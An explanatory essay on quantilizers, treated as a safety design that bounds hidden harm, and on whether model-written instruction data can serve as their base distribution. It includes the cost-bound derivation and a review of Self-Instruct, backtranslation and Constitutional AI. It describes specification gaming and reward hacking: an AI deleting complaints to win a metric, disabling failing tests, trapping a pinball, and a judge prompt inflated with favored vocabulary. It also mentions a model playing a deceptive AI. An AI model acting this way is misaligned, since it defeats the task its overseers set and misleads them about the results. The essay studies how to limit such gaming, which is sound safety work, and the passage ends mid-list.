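# Synthetic and distilled instruction data as the base distribution of a quantilizer

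## Quantilizers, base distributions and the cost bound

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI agent that pursues a goal without trying to achieve it as fully as possible. It starts from a probability distribution over possible actions, called the base distribution, ranks the actions by a score, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics. MIRI's *New paper* announced and summarized her paper. The design is appealing because, for any harm the score leaves out, the quantilizer's expected harm is guaranteed to be at most a fixed multiple of the expected harm from the base distribution.

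Taylor suggested human behavior as the base, with each action weighted by how likely a person is to take it. A language model is also a probability distribution that one can sample from, so it is an obvious candidate. But many language models now train on synthetic instruction data, meaning example tasks and answers that a model wrote in whole or in part, and that model has often itself been trained to score well. Such a base reflects human behavior only indirectly. Working out how this affects the guarantee requires first deriving the guarantee, which takes a few lines of algebra.

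### Maximizing an imperfect score

Designers can rarely specify everything they want, so they give a system a number to raise that tracks it fairly well. A system that is good at raising the number can do so without doing what the designers wanted. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists some well-known cases. A program learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures selected for speed grew long legs and fell over.

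The same problem occurs with language models. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which one model judged another's explanations. One automatic revision of the prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had added vocabulary the judge favored, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how maximizing a flawed reward can go wrong. A model produces one of three outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, so anyone who checked it against ordinary outputs would find it useful. But it rates the third output highest, so a maximizer always picks the worst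 output, which ordinary sampling rarely produces. This is a reason to limit how far an agent may move from ordinary sampling.

### The definition and the bound

The base distribution gives action a probability γ(a), and U(a) is the action's score, which in Taylor's setting is expected utility. For a fraction q between 0 and 1, a q-quantilizer ranks the actions from best score to worst and takes actions from the top until they make up a share q of the base probability. It then samples from this slice in proportion to γ, so an action in the slice has probability γ(a)/q and any other action has probability zero. If the cutoff falls in the middle of an action, only the part of its base probability that fits is counted. "The top tenth" here means a tenth of the base probability, which may be a single common action or thousands of rare ones.

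With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it turns into a maximizer that can choose only among actions the base distribution could have produced.

Now let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. From the definition,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.

This is a ratio bound: no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base. Next take any cost function c, a measure of harm that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

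E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a)·c(a)/q = E_γ[c]/q.

Under this cost bound, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows what c is, so c can be a harm that no one thought of when writing the score.

The derivation requires c to be non-negative, so the bound covers only harms. Suppose ordinary human actions carry large hidden harms and equally large hidden benefits, which cancel out on average. A quantilizer may then multiply the harms and lose the benefits. Taylor recognized this weakness in the proposal. Carey proves a sharper version, that only plain imitation of the base distribution has any performance guarantee if the part of the objective that the score omits can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad.

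Taylor also showed that no other rule gets a higher expected score for a given level of protection. Suppose we want a distribution P over actions whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's for every possible cost function. For a cost function that is zero except at one action a, this requires P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, so each action's probability is capped. The expected score is highest when the highest-scoring action gets as much probability as its cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how the quantilizer assigns them. By contrast, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of score and resemblance to the base can settle on a single action, and if that action is very rare under the base, its hidden cost can be arbitrarily large.

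It is less clear how well this works in practice. Carey built three simulated tasks with deliberately wrong scores, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward, and used recorded human play as the base. Standard reinforcement learning gamed the score in all three, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, one of which was the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The agents had only samples from the base and only approximated a quantilizer, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but they suggest that an approximate quantilizer can easily lose its advantage over imitation.

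### A worked example

Suppose a company asks an AI assistant to reduce its number of open customer complaints. The score is the percentage of complaints that no longer show as open on Friday. The cost, which the assistant never sees, is harm to customers, measured in arbitrary units. The base distribution describes what the company's clerks tend to do.

| Action | Base probability | Score | Hidden cost | Probability at q = 0.5 | Probability at q = 0.1 |
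| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer in order of arrival | 0.50 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer the easy ones first | 0.30 | 55 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Fix the fault behind most complaints | 0.15 | 70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Send a vague reply and close the file | 0.04 | 80 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Delete the complaints | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The clerks' expected score is 51.2 and their expected cost is 1.5. A maximizer deletes the complaints, which gives a score of 100 and a cost of 100.

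At q = 0.5 the expected score rises to 62.4 and the expected cost to 3.0, which equals the limit of 1.5/0.5. The bound is tight because every action with a hidden cost lies in the top half by score. At q = 0.1 the score is 77 and the cost is 12, against a limit of 15. The gap of 3 arises because "answer the easy ones first" contributes to the base distribution's expected cost but is outside the top tenth by score. At q = 0.01 only deletion is left, so the quantilizer chooses the same action as a maximizer.

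### When the bound becomes vacuous

Many of the harms people worry about either happen or don't. For these, let c be 1 for a harmful action and 0 for any other. The base's expected cost is then its harm rate p, the probability that one draw from it is harmful, and the cost bound limits the quantilizer's harm rate to p/q. Since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, the full statement is

probability of harm ≤ min(1, p/q).

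If one base action in a thousand is harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer does harm at most 1% of the time and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 10%. The bound rules out nothing once q is as small as p, the harmful fraction of base actions, because the limit is then 100%, as it is here at q = 0.001.

Real quantilizers sometimes do better than this bound. But if the harmful actions are the highest-scoring ones, they fill the slice first, and the probability of harm is exactly p/q, up to a maximum of 1. This case is plausible because actions that exploit a flaw in the score, such as deleting the complaints, tend to score very well.

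An old objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer to do the work. MIRI answers that a quantilizer avoids this if delegating would be bizarre under the base distribution. The same formula applies, with p as the base rate of delegation, so the strength of MIRI's answer depends on how small p is compared with q.

The claim that a quantilizer is safe depends on both the cost bound and the expected cost of the base distribution. The bound is arithmetic, and holds whether the base describes careful clerks, a language model or random noise. How safe the agent is in absolute terms depends on the base's expected cost, which the arithmetic doesn't determine. Carey's version explicitly assumes that the base's expected hidden loss is at most some number k, and derives a loss of at most k/q. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum,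 likewise assumes that an unknown cost has an expectation of at most 1 under the reference distribution.

The bound is useful only if the base's expected cost is low. If the base in the table deleted complaints 10% of the time instead of 1%, and answered in order of arrival 41% of the time instead of 50%, its expected cost would rise from 1.5 to 10.5. The 0.1-quantilizer would then delete the complaints every time, at a cost of 100, and still satisfy the bound, because the limit would now be 105. Similarly, the bound still holds when a model's imitation of clerks replaces the clerks, but someone has to establish the new base's expected cost.

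### Language models as base distributions

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a language model as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and draws one, stopping when it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. If a complete response counts as one action, the distribution over responses to a given prompt is a base distribution in Taylor's sense.

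A language model used as the base distribution rules out almost nothing. Wahi points out that the softmax function, the usual last step in computing token probabilities, gives every permitted finite text some probability above zero. This includes harmful responses, though one may be so unlikely that nobody would ever see it in practice, so any protection has to come from harmful responses being rare.

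How rare they are depends on training. Developers first fit a model to a very large body of text, then usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, which is the same kind of training on a much smaller set of instruction-response pairs. For each pair, fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the response's tokens more probable given the instruction. Over the whole dataset, this moves the model toward the distribution that the responses came from. The training step doesn't select for good responses. If one response in a hundred gives dangerous advice, a model that fits the data perfectly will give dangerous advice at the same rate. Any selection happens earlier, when someone decides who or what writes the responses and which of them to keep.

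One can quantilize such a model without listing all possible responses, by drawing N of them, scoring them, and picking one at random from the top qN. The ratio bound still holds exactly. On average, Nγ(a) of the draws are copies of response a, and each copy has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being picked, so the probability of returning a is at most γ(a)/q. A comment under the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends this kind of sampling for people who trust their model to predict the safe distribution, giving the example of a language model before any reinforcement learning.

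Practitioners more often use best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution of the returned response. If F is the share of the base that scores no higher than a given response, and F⁻ the share that scores strictly lower, best-of-n returns that response with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. This is never more than n times the response's base probability, because a response must be among the n draws to be returned, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw. So best-of-n satisfies the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

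Best-of-10 has the same cap of 10 as a 0.1-quantilizer but selects high-scoring responses less reliably, as Taylor's optimality result implies. When no single response has much probability, best-of-10 returns a response from outside the top tenth about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), which a 0.1-quantilizer never does. The best-of-10 response outscores a fresh draw from the base about 91% of the time, compared with 95% for the quantilizer's response.

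Raising n loosens the cap. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows the effect in models that turn images and instructions into actions. As n grows, selection increasingly favors candidates whose scores are too optimistic. Spreading the choice over several high scorers helped modestly, but going too wide lost most of the benefit of selection.

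Work on language models usually measures departure from a base by another quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For distributions P and γ it is

KL(P‖γ) = E_P[log(P(y)/γ(y))],

the average, over responses y from P, of the logarithm of how much more likely P makes them. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Supervised fine-tuning amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the data's distribution and the model's, and reinforcement learning on language models commonly subtracts a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model near its starting point.

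A small KL divergence doesn't give a cost bound, because it limits only the average log of the probability ratio. Suppose the base produces some catastrophic response once in a billion draws, and a new distribution P produces it once in a hundred but otherwise matches the base. P makes that response ten million times as likely, yet its KL divergence from the base is only about 0.15, because the ratio is counted through its logarithm and with a weight of 1%. Beirami and colleagues prove an upper limit of log n − (n−1)/n on the KL divergence of best-of-n, which is about 0.19 for best-of-2. Best-of-2 can never make any response more than twice as likely. P can therefore have a smaller KL divergence from the base than best-of-2 does, even though its catastrophe rate is ten million times the base's.

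Both measures are Rényi divergences, a family that runs from KL to the logarithm of the largest ratio. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds best-of-n across the family, and the bound rises to log n for the largest ratio, which matches the cap of n. The choice of which divergence to penalize changes the optimal distribution. An agent that maximizes score minus a KL penalty multiplies each response's base probability by an exponential function of its score, so a response with an extreme score can get an extreme boost. If the penalty is on the largest ratio instead, the optimal distribution is a quantilizer.

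### Selecting at every step

The cost bound covers one draw. Agents usually make many decisions in a row, and quantilizing each one separately differs from quantilizing the whole sequence. In Taylor's example, a player plays two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and receiving that much utility. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 1/8.

An agent that quantilizes the pair jointly draws from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those whose sum is at least 1.5. An agent that quantilizes each game separately draws each number from the top eighth of its own range, between 0.875 and 1. Suppose all of the hidden cost falls on pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair 1 time in 64. Joint quantilizing does so 1 time in 8, so its expected cost is 8 times the base's, the most the bound allows. Separate quantilizing does so every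 time, so its expected cost is 64 times the base's. With m decisions quantilized separately, the factor can reach (1/q)^m, and something similar can happen when one model's selected outputs train the next.

The factors of 1/q do not multiply across decisions if the total cost is the sum of separate costs for each decision, since each term then grows by at most 1/q and so does the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions by replacing the arbitrary unknown cost with a more structured penalty. Taylor was wary of assuming additive costs and gave an example. A trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and its base distribution is a coin flip. Another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros, and after a million of them runs the file as a program. No single decision can be more than twice as likely as under the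 base distribution, so on the additive assumption the trader is at most twice as costly as coin flipping. Yet it could still spell out the code of a dangerous AI, bit by bit. Taylor did not expect independent quantilizing to do this, but it would be acceptable under the additive assumption.

In text generation, too, selection can apply to whole sequences or to steps. In blockwise best-of-n, the system draws n candidates for the next block of text, keeps the best one, and repeats. Beirami and colleagues show that the limit on KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of blocks. The cap on the ratio between a response's probability and its probability under the base grows much faster, because the caps for each block multiply. With n = 4 and ten blocks, a response can become up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the base, while best-of-4 on whole responses caps the ratio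 at 4. Developers still have a reason to select blockwise, because it generally reaches a similar tradeoff between reward and KL divergence with about a tenth as many candidates per selection.

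## What human origin contributes to the safety argument

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, the reference page on a forum where Taylor and others have discussed the idea, describes a quantilizer as choosing from "a distribution of human-like actions". The cost bound needs no such condition. Human origin comes in one step earlier, as a reason to think that the base's expected cost is low to begin with. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

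1. People have acted this way very many times, in situations like this one, and we know how it turned out.
2. They were rarely searching for actions that exploit the score the machine will use.
3. The learned base distribution reproduces their behavior.
4. So the base distribution's expected cost is low.

MIRI gives the example of a system whose task is to cure cancer. The system could lower the cancer rate by raising the rate of some other fatal illness, but a quantilizer is unlikely to try this if it is bizarre under the base distribution. It would be bizarre under a human base, by premises 1 and 2, because doctors don't do this and don't choose treatments by searching for whatever gives the lowest cancer count.

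Each premise holds only to some degree. A quantilizer can multiply the remaining cost by up to 1/q, so a premise may hold well enough to be useful at q = 0.1 but not at q = 0.001.

### What the track record covers

We have a very large sample of human behavior. Suppose people have performed a task a million times without a disaster, and those occasions were independent and typical. Then, with 95% confidence, the disaster rate is below about three in a million (by the usual rule of 3 divided by the number of trials). A 0.001-quantilizer that uses this behavior as its base distribution would cause a disaster at most 0.3% of the time.

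The breadth of this experience probably matters more than its size. The cost bound covers harms that nobody has named, but evidence about a base's expected cost rarely does, because a test finds only the harms its designers thought to measure. A company and its customers, however, already live with whatever harm its clerks do in their ordinary work, measured or not. Someone can reasonably judge the total tolerable without being able to list what is in it. This fails for harms that take a long time to show, such as those from asbestos, which builders installed for decades before most people understood what it did.

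The actions in the record were also taken by people. The bound compares one cost function under two distributions, so c(a) has to mean the same in both. When a clerk sends a vague reply, the customer can call back and reach a colleague. If one system handles every complaint, the same reply may do more harm than it did from a clerk. The inequality still holds, but the relevant base cost is now that of a machine acting as clerks do, and nobody has long experience of that.

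Human origin is much better evidence against outlandish harms than against familiar ones, because ordinary human actions can be harmful too. If one programmer in a hundred would switch off a failing test instead of fixing the fault, and the score counts failing tests, a 0.01-quantilizer may switch off the test every time. The designer can reduce this risk by recording careful experts instead of average workers, or by choosing a larger q. But relying on experts makes the safety argument depend on how well the designer picks them, and a larger q gives up some of the improvement that was the reason to quantilize.

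### People who game the score

A quantilizer reaches its worst harm rate, p/q, when the harmful actions are also the top-scoring ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes how this happens under the name "extremal Goodhart". A score may correlate with a goal over the ordinary range of actions, but strong optimization then pushes the system out of that range to where the correlation fails. Human actions stay within the ordinary range if the people weren't themselves optimizing hard for the score.

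People often do optimize for a measure. Goodhart's law comes from Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Teachers whose pay depends on test results, for example, teach to the test. If the company with the complaints backlog had been paying its clerks a bonus for a low count on Friday, their records would probably contain more vague replies and more deletions, even though humans would still have written all of them. So premise 2 depends on the incentives people worked under, which a designer can investigate by finding out what the people in the data were paid or praised for.

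The premise also covers only actions that people came up with themselves. *Embedded Agency* points out that human judgment isn't trustworthy on proposals that have been heavily optimized to look good to humans. A person who approves a machine's proposals may let through exploits they would never have thought of.

### From people to a model of people

Nobody can write down the distribution of human behavior, so a designer has to learn it. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) describes a natural way to do this, which is to train a language model on human text and then prompt it. The prompt states that the speaker is a good person who wants to accomplish the task, and that a description of how they intend to do it follows.

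Training a model on human text produces a distribution over what people write, which differs from what they do. People write thrillers and plans they never carry out. A poisoning in a novel harms no one, but a system that acts on the text it generates could poison someone, so the harmlessness of novels is not evidence that such a system is safe.

A model may also be unable to do a task the way people do it. Taylor's post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI and a person who can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but by different methods. If the AI imitates how the person fills in the grid, it will usually fail to solve the puzzle. A quantilizer with this imitation as its base will rarely solve it either, unless the designer lets it depart very far from the base. A penalty that limits average departure, such as KL divergence, may let the AI solve the puzzle, but there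 is no guarantee that it will do so in a human way, so the human track record no longer covers what it does.

*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people, uses two procedures. For models without instruction tuning, it reads the probability the model gives each answer option as its next token. Even a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, puts up to 98% of its probability on the options offered. For instruction-tuned models, it prompts the model to write out a predicted distribution of answers. Only the first procedure measures the probabilities a quantilizer would sample from. An instruction-tuned model might correctly predict that 30% of people would pick an option, yet pick it only 1% of the time when asked to choose.

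Very accurate learning can also make the base distribution too narrow. With enough information about a person and a situation, an excellent predictor would put almost all its probability on one action, leaving no useful variation in human behavior to select from. Suppose that action gets 99.5% and the other 0.5% is the predictor's error. If the erroneous actions score higher, they make up half of the top 1%, so a 0.01-quantilizer picks one of them half the time.

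One way to restore the spread is to vary the circumstances. The predictor could estimate what the person would do if the options came in another order, or if a random word had just crossed their mind. Many reasonable plans never occur to people, so small changes like these should bring out alternatives they would have been content with. This seems fine for most decisions, but it can go wrong when the changed circumstance is relevant to the choice, as when the predictor imagines a warmer room and the decision is whether to wear a jacket.

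### Rare samples and unusual authors

A language model's outputs vary widely for a different reason, which is that a short prompt leaves open who is writing. A single sample from Jermyn's prompt gives roughly what a good person would do, which is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. To get more out of the model, the user can ask for an extremely capable person, or draw many samples and keep the best. Either way, the output shifts toward authors who are rare in the training text. Jermyn worries that the model might play a biologist more capable than anyone alive, whose invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier, or a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a good human biologist.

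The cost bound does cover this case. If the model plays such a character once in a million samples, a 0.001-quantilizer does so at most once in a thousand. But prompting can add a factor of its own. Insofar as a prompt works like conditioning on the author, asking for a kind of author who accounts for a share s of the base can make any response up to 1/s times as likely, because

P(a | author) = P(a and author)/s ≤ P(a)/s.

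Asking for a one-in-ten-thousand talent and then quantilizing at q = 0.1 can therefore make an output up to 100,000 times as likely as it was under the original human distribution. Someone who looked only at q would think the limit was 10 times.

Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to a generative model, since it adds danger to the extent that it adds power. It also uses a lot of compute for what it achieves, because picking the best of a thousand samples amounts to about ten bits of selection but takes a thousand times as much compute as drawing one. A commenter replies that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than agents built some other way, not to make generative models safer, and that this applies when the training distribution really is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter worries more about a training distribution that was unsafe in the first place.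 Training a student model on the filtered data could perhaps reduce the compute needed.

The commenter is right about what the theorem offers, but the reply does not show that the training distribution is safe. Training a student, as suggested, would also change the base distribution. If the filtered data consists of the model's own best outputs, the student learns from selected machine text, and a quantilizer built on the student has a base distribution one step further removed from human text.

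Another commenter suggests repeatedly training the model on its own outputs. Requests for pretty good biology would then produce gradually better work, and the user would never have to ask for the world's best biologist. Jermyn grants that gradual improvement might keep the model from suddenly switching from depicting humans to depicting AIs. He doesn't find this very comforting, because he thinks a continuous path from a median human to a very dangerous misaligned model is entirely plausible.

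### Adequate demonstrations

Carey turns the informal argument into an exact condition. He splits an action's true performance into two parts,

U*(a) = U(a) + I(a),

where U is the score and I, the implicit reward, is everything the designer cares about but left out. The demonstrations follow a distribution D, which is the base distribution here. They are k-adequate if

E_D[I(a)] ≥ −k,

that is, if the unstated part of the reward averages at least −k over what the demonstrators do. The reasoning is that a good teacher may leave some requirement out of the instructions, but then has to demonstrate it. A driving instructor who forgets to mention red lights should at least stop at them.

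The guarantee also requires an upper limit b on I, so that no action is better than its score indicates by more than b. A q-quantilizer's expected performance then satisfies

E_Q[U*] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

This follows from applying the cost bound to b − I, which is never negative and averages at most b + k under D. With b = 0, the quantilizer loses at most k/q, as before. A positive b weakens the guarantee because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average. For example, with k = 1 and b = 5, the demonstrators might get an implicit reward of +5 nine times out of ten and −55 the tenth time, which averages −1. If the harmful tenth has the highest scores, a 0.1-quantilizer gets −55 every time. With b = 0, it could get no less than −10.

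Carey's condition sets an upper limit on I, which is a lower limit on hidden cost because hidden cost is −I. A single action can therefore be arbitrarily catastrophic, provided it is rare enough under D for the average of I to stay above −k. One comment on Jermyn's post reverses the condition by making the guarantee depend on an upper limit to each action's hidden cost.

If *I* instead has a lower limit and no upper limit, Carey shows that either maximizing the score or plain imitation gives the best guarantee, and that a quantilizer in between does worse. So the case for quantilizing on a human base depends on the score leaving out mainly harms to avoid. If it leaves out mainly other things, the quality of the demonstrations can't make up for that.

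### The three experiments

Carey's three simulated tasks put this to work with human demonstrations. A trajectory is the recording of one episode of play.

| Task | Human trajectories | Score given to the agent | True performance | What the maximizer did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right at each step | Minus 1 per step | Stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't go to the finish |
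| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Duration plus distance traveled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The experimenter played all the Mountain Car episodes by hand. Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper episodes in about four hours. The paper's breakdown of the Hopper episodes (1,462 and 2,273) adds up to 100 fewer than its total. The pinball games came from an existing dataset, the Atari Grand Challenge. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the trajectories by score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them.

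The abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. However, plain imitation did better than quantilization in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, and in Hopper only the strictest setting, q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation.

Hopper is the most informative of the three about human origin because its implicit reward has no upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply. The quantilizer did well because human episodes with more forward lean also tended to be better, which made the 1% with the most lean a good set to imitate. The maximizer wasn't confined to human ways of moving, and it found a lean that ends in a fall. The human-imitation argument relies on this pattern, in which the score is a decent guide only within human behavior.

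In Video Pinball, the only task that the guarantee covers, the problem was probably in the training. A smaller q should raise the score, and it did in the other two tasks, but Video Pinball showed no clear trend. The networks apparently failed to learn what distinguished the high-scoring games. They had very little data to learn from, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games.

### Human origin as evidence

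Taylor's 2016 post *Another view of quantilizers* shows that the theorem assumes little about where the base distribution comes from. The designer has an estimate of the true objective and a guarantee that, on average over some base distribution, the estimate isn't much too high. An adversary picks the worst objective consistent with that guarantee. The designer picks a distribution over actions or does nothing, which is worth zero. The designer's best choice is a quantilizer for some q if its guaranteed value is positive, and doing nothing otherwise. Nothing in this setup requires the base distribution to come from people. Carey defines D as coming from human demonstrations, but his proof uses only D's average implicit reward and the ratio bound.

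Human origin is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe base. A company could write a hundred stock replies, have a lawyer check each one, and use a uniform draw from them as its base. No clerk ever behaved like that, but the base's expected cost is probably lower than the clerks'. A base fitted to the conversations of con artists would be entirely human in origin and have a very high expected cost. Human origin is evidence about the size of k, and other evidence can outweigh or replace it.

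The choice of q depends on an estimate of the base distribution's average error. In *Embedded Agency*'s version, a designer who trusts that this error is at most c, and will accept a risk of r, keeps the top c/r of the base. With c = 0.001 and r = 0.05, that is the top 2%. If the average error is really 0.01, the same setting carries a risk of up to 0.5, and the scores look just as good. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate their error. It warns that keeping a smaller fraction will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

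A model-written base has to supply this number without a human record. If the model itself is the base, though, nobody needs to learn an imitation of it, so premise 3 is unnecessary. Samples are also easy to generate in large numbers. The top hundredth of a million samples is 10,000 examples, whereas Carey had four pinball games.

Replacing the track record is harder. Tests can estimate how often the model causes the harms testers look for, but for harms nobody has listed, there is no long experience with the model's behavior to rely on. The human track record could still be used if no response were more than R times as likely from the model as from people. The model's expected harm would then be at most R times theirs, and that of a quantilizer built on it would be at most R/q times theirs.

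The designer also needs a substitute for the premise that people weren't searching for exploits. This means finding out what score the model that generated the data was trained to maximize, and how closely it resembles the score the quantilizer will use. If the two scores share a flaw, the data may contain many responses that exploit it, and the quantilizer will rank those first.

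## Data a model writes and revises for itself

To find out which score shaped a synthetic dataset, a designer has to know how its developers made it, mainly who or what wrote the instructions and the responses, and what selected or changed them afterwards.

Who or what wrote the responses usually matters most, because fine-tuning moves the model toward the distribution they came from. The instructions determine which situations the data covers, so a dataset of recipe requests is poor evidence of how a model will behave with access to a bank account. Selection steps, which keep, reweight or rewrite responses according to a score or a principle, can move the data far from what its writer would ordinarily produce.

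If the writer is a model, the same questions apply to the data it learned from, and to the data behind any earlier model. This chain of models, data and selection steps is the dataset's lineage. It includes a human-derived ancestor, which is the latest distribution fitted to human-written text without reward-based selection. The human track record can support a machine-written base only through this ancestor, and that support depends on how much each later step can change the probability of a harmful response.

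### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) generated the *Self-Instruct* data with the original GPT-3, a pretrained model, meaning one trained only to predict text. The data therefore stayed close to the human-derived distribution that GPT-3 had learned.

The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. They showed GPT-3 a list of eight instructions, usually six written by people and two it had written earlier, and let it continue the list. For each new instruction, GPT-3 wrote an input, if the task needed one, then the answer. For classification tasks, writing the input first tended to produce inputs that all had the same label. For grammar checking, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences. So for classification tasks it wrote the label first and then an input to match.

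Simple filters then removed some of the results. An instruction entered the pool only if its word overlap with every existing instruction, measured by ROUGE-L, was below 0.7. The filters also dropped instructions that mentioned images or graphs, duplicate examples, examples with the same input but different answers, and answers that merely repeated the input. The remaining 52,445 instructions and their 82,439 examples cost about $600 to produce. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

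GPT-3 therefore wrote almost all of the instructions and responses. The filters removed repetition and broken formats but did not check whether responses were correct or harmful. One of the researchers later examined 200 random examples and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, 79% of the inputs were appropriate and 58% of the responses were acceptable. All three parts were acceptable in 54% of the examples.

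A model that fits this data perfectly would give an unacceptable response about 42% of the time. If the quantilizer's score can't detect those failures, the cost bound on them is vacuous at any q of 0.42 or less. Many of the failures are probably wrong answers to harmless questions, so the expected cost could still be low. But the researcher wasn't looking for dangerous responses, and even if none of the 200 audited examples contained one, the rate could be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of 3.

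Training on this rather poor data still worked well. GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with private user data and human annotations, scored 40.8.

GPT-3 wrote the examples at temperature 0, which is also a form of selection. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1, the model draws each token with the probability it assigns to it, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Suppose an answer has 25 tokens and each was the model's first choice with probability 0.8. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce this exact answer about 0.4% of the time. Temperature 0 produces it every time, which makes it about 265 times as likely. Temperature 0 can make the data safer, because a harmful answer that the model would give once in a thousand draws will usually disappear. But if the most probable tokens lead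 to a bad answer, the model will give that answer every time.

Wang and colleagues also kept the instructions and inputs but had a later InstructGPT model rewrite the answers. It was the best general-purpose model then available, and fine-tuning on its answers improved the resulting model by 10%. Alpaca, an open model from 2023, was also trained on a stronger model's answers to Self-Instruct tasks. Two versions of such a dataset can have identical instructions but different lineages, because the new answers come from an optimized model.

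### People's responses, a model's instructions

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, had a model write instructions for responses that people had written. The researchers, at Meta, first trained the company's language model, LLaMA, to predict the instruction from the response, using 3,200 highly rated instruction-response pairs by human contributors. Then they gave it 502,133 passages from web pages and had it write an instruction that each passage would answer.

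A second model, trained on the same 3,200 pairs in the usual direction, rated the new pairs on a five-point scale, and the researchers fine-tuned on the highest-rated ones. Without this selection, adding more pairs didn't improve the model's ability to follow instructions.

It is tempting to think that such data inherits a human track record, since people wrote every response. But they wrote them as web pages. A veterinary page that gives a dose for horses is harmless where it stands, and dangerous as the answer to someone who asks how much to take. The probabilities change too. Let w(y) be a passage's share of the web text and b(x|y) the probability that the model writes instruction x for it. By Bayes' rule, the share of y among the responses to x is

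P(y|x) = w(y)·b(x|y)/P(x) ≤ w(y)/P(x),

where P(x) is the chance of getting instruction x from a random passage. If one passage in a million leads to a given instruction, a passage can be up to a million times as common among the responses to that instruction as it is on the web. Most of this concentration is intended, because questions about bread should get passages about bread. It does mean that a low rate of harmful text on the web as a whole doesn't guarantee a low rate in the answers to a particular question.

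*FineInstructions* (2026) applies a similar idea at a much larger scale, turning existing documents into instruction-answer pairs, about three per document. Its larger dataset has about 300 billion tokens, and the researchers used the pairs to pretrain models with 1.8 billion parameters. If developers adopt this method widely, a newly pretrained model will no longer be a starting point derived purely from human writing, because its training text will already contain a great deal of model writing.

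### Critique and revision

In Self-Instruct and backtranslation, the developers either keep or discard each piece of text. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had a model revise its own answers. They started with a model already trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and further training raises the score that the preference model gives. People had judged only helpfulness for this model, so it often helped with harmful requests too.

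The supervised stage of the method works like this:

1. The model gets a request that is meant to provoke a harmful response, and answers it.
2. A fixed instruction asks the model to criticize its answer according to a principle, for example by identifying anything unethical or illegal in it.
3. Another fixed instruction asks the model to rewrite the answer accordingly.
4. The process repeats, with a principle drawn at random each time from a set of 16, until there are four rewrites.
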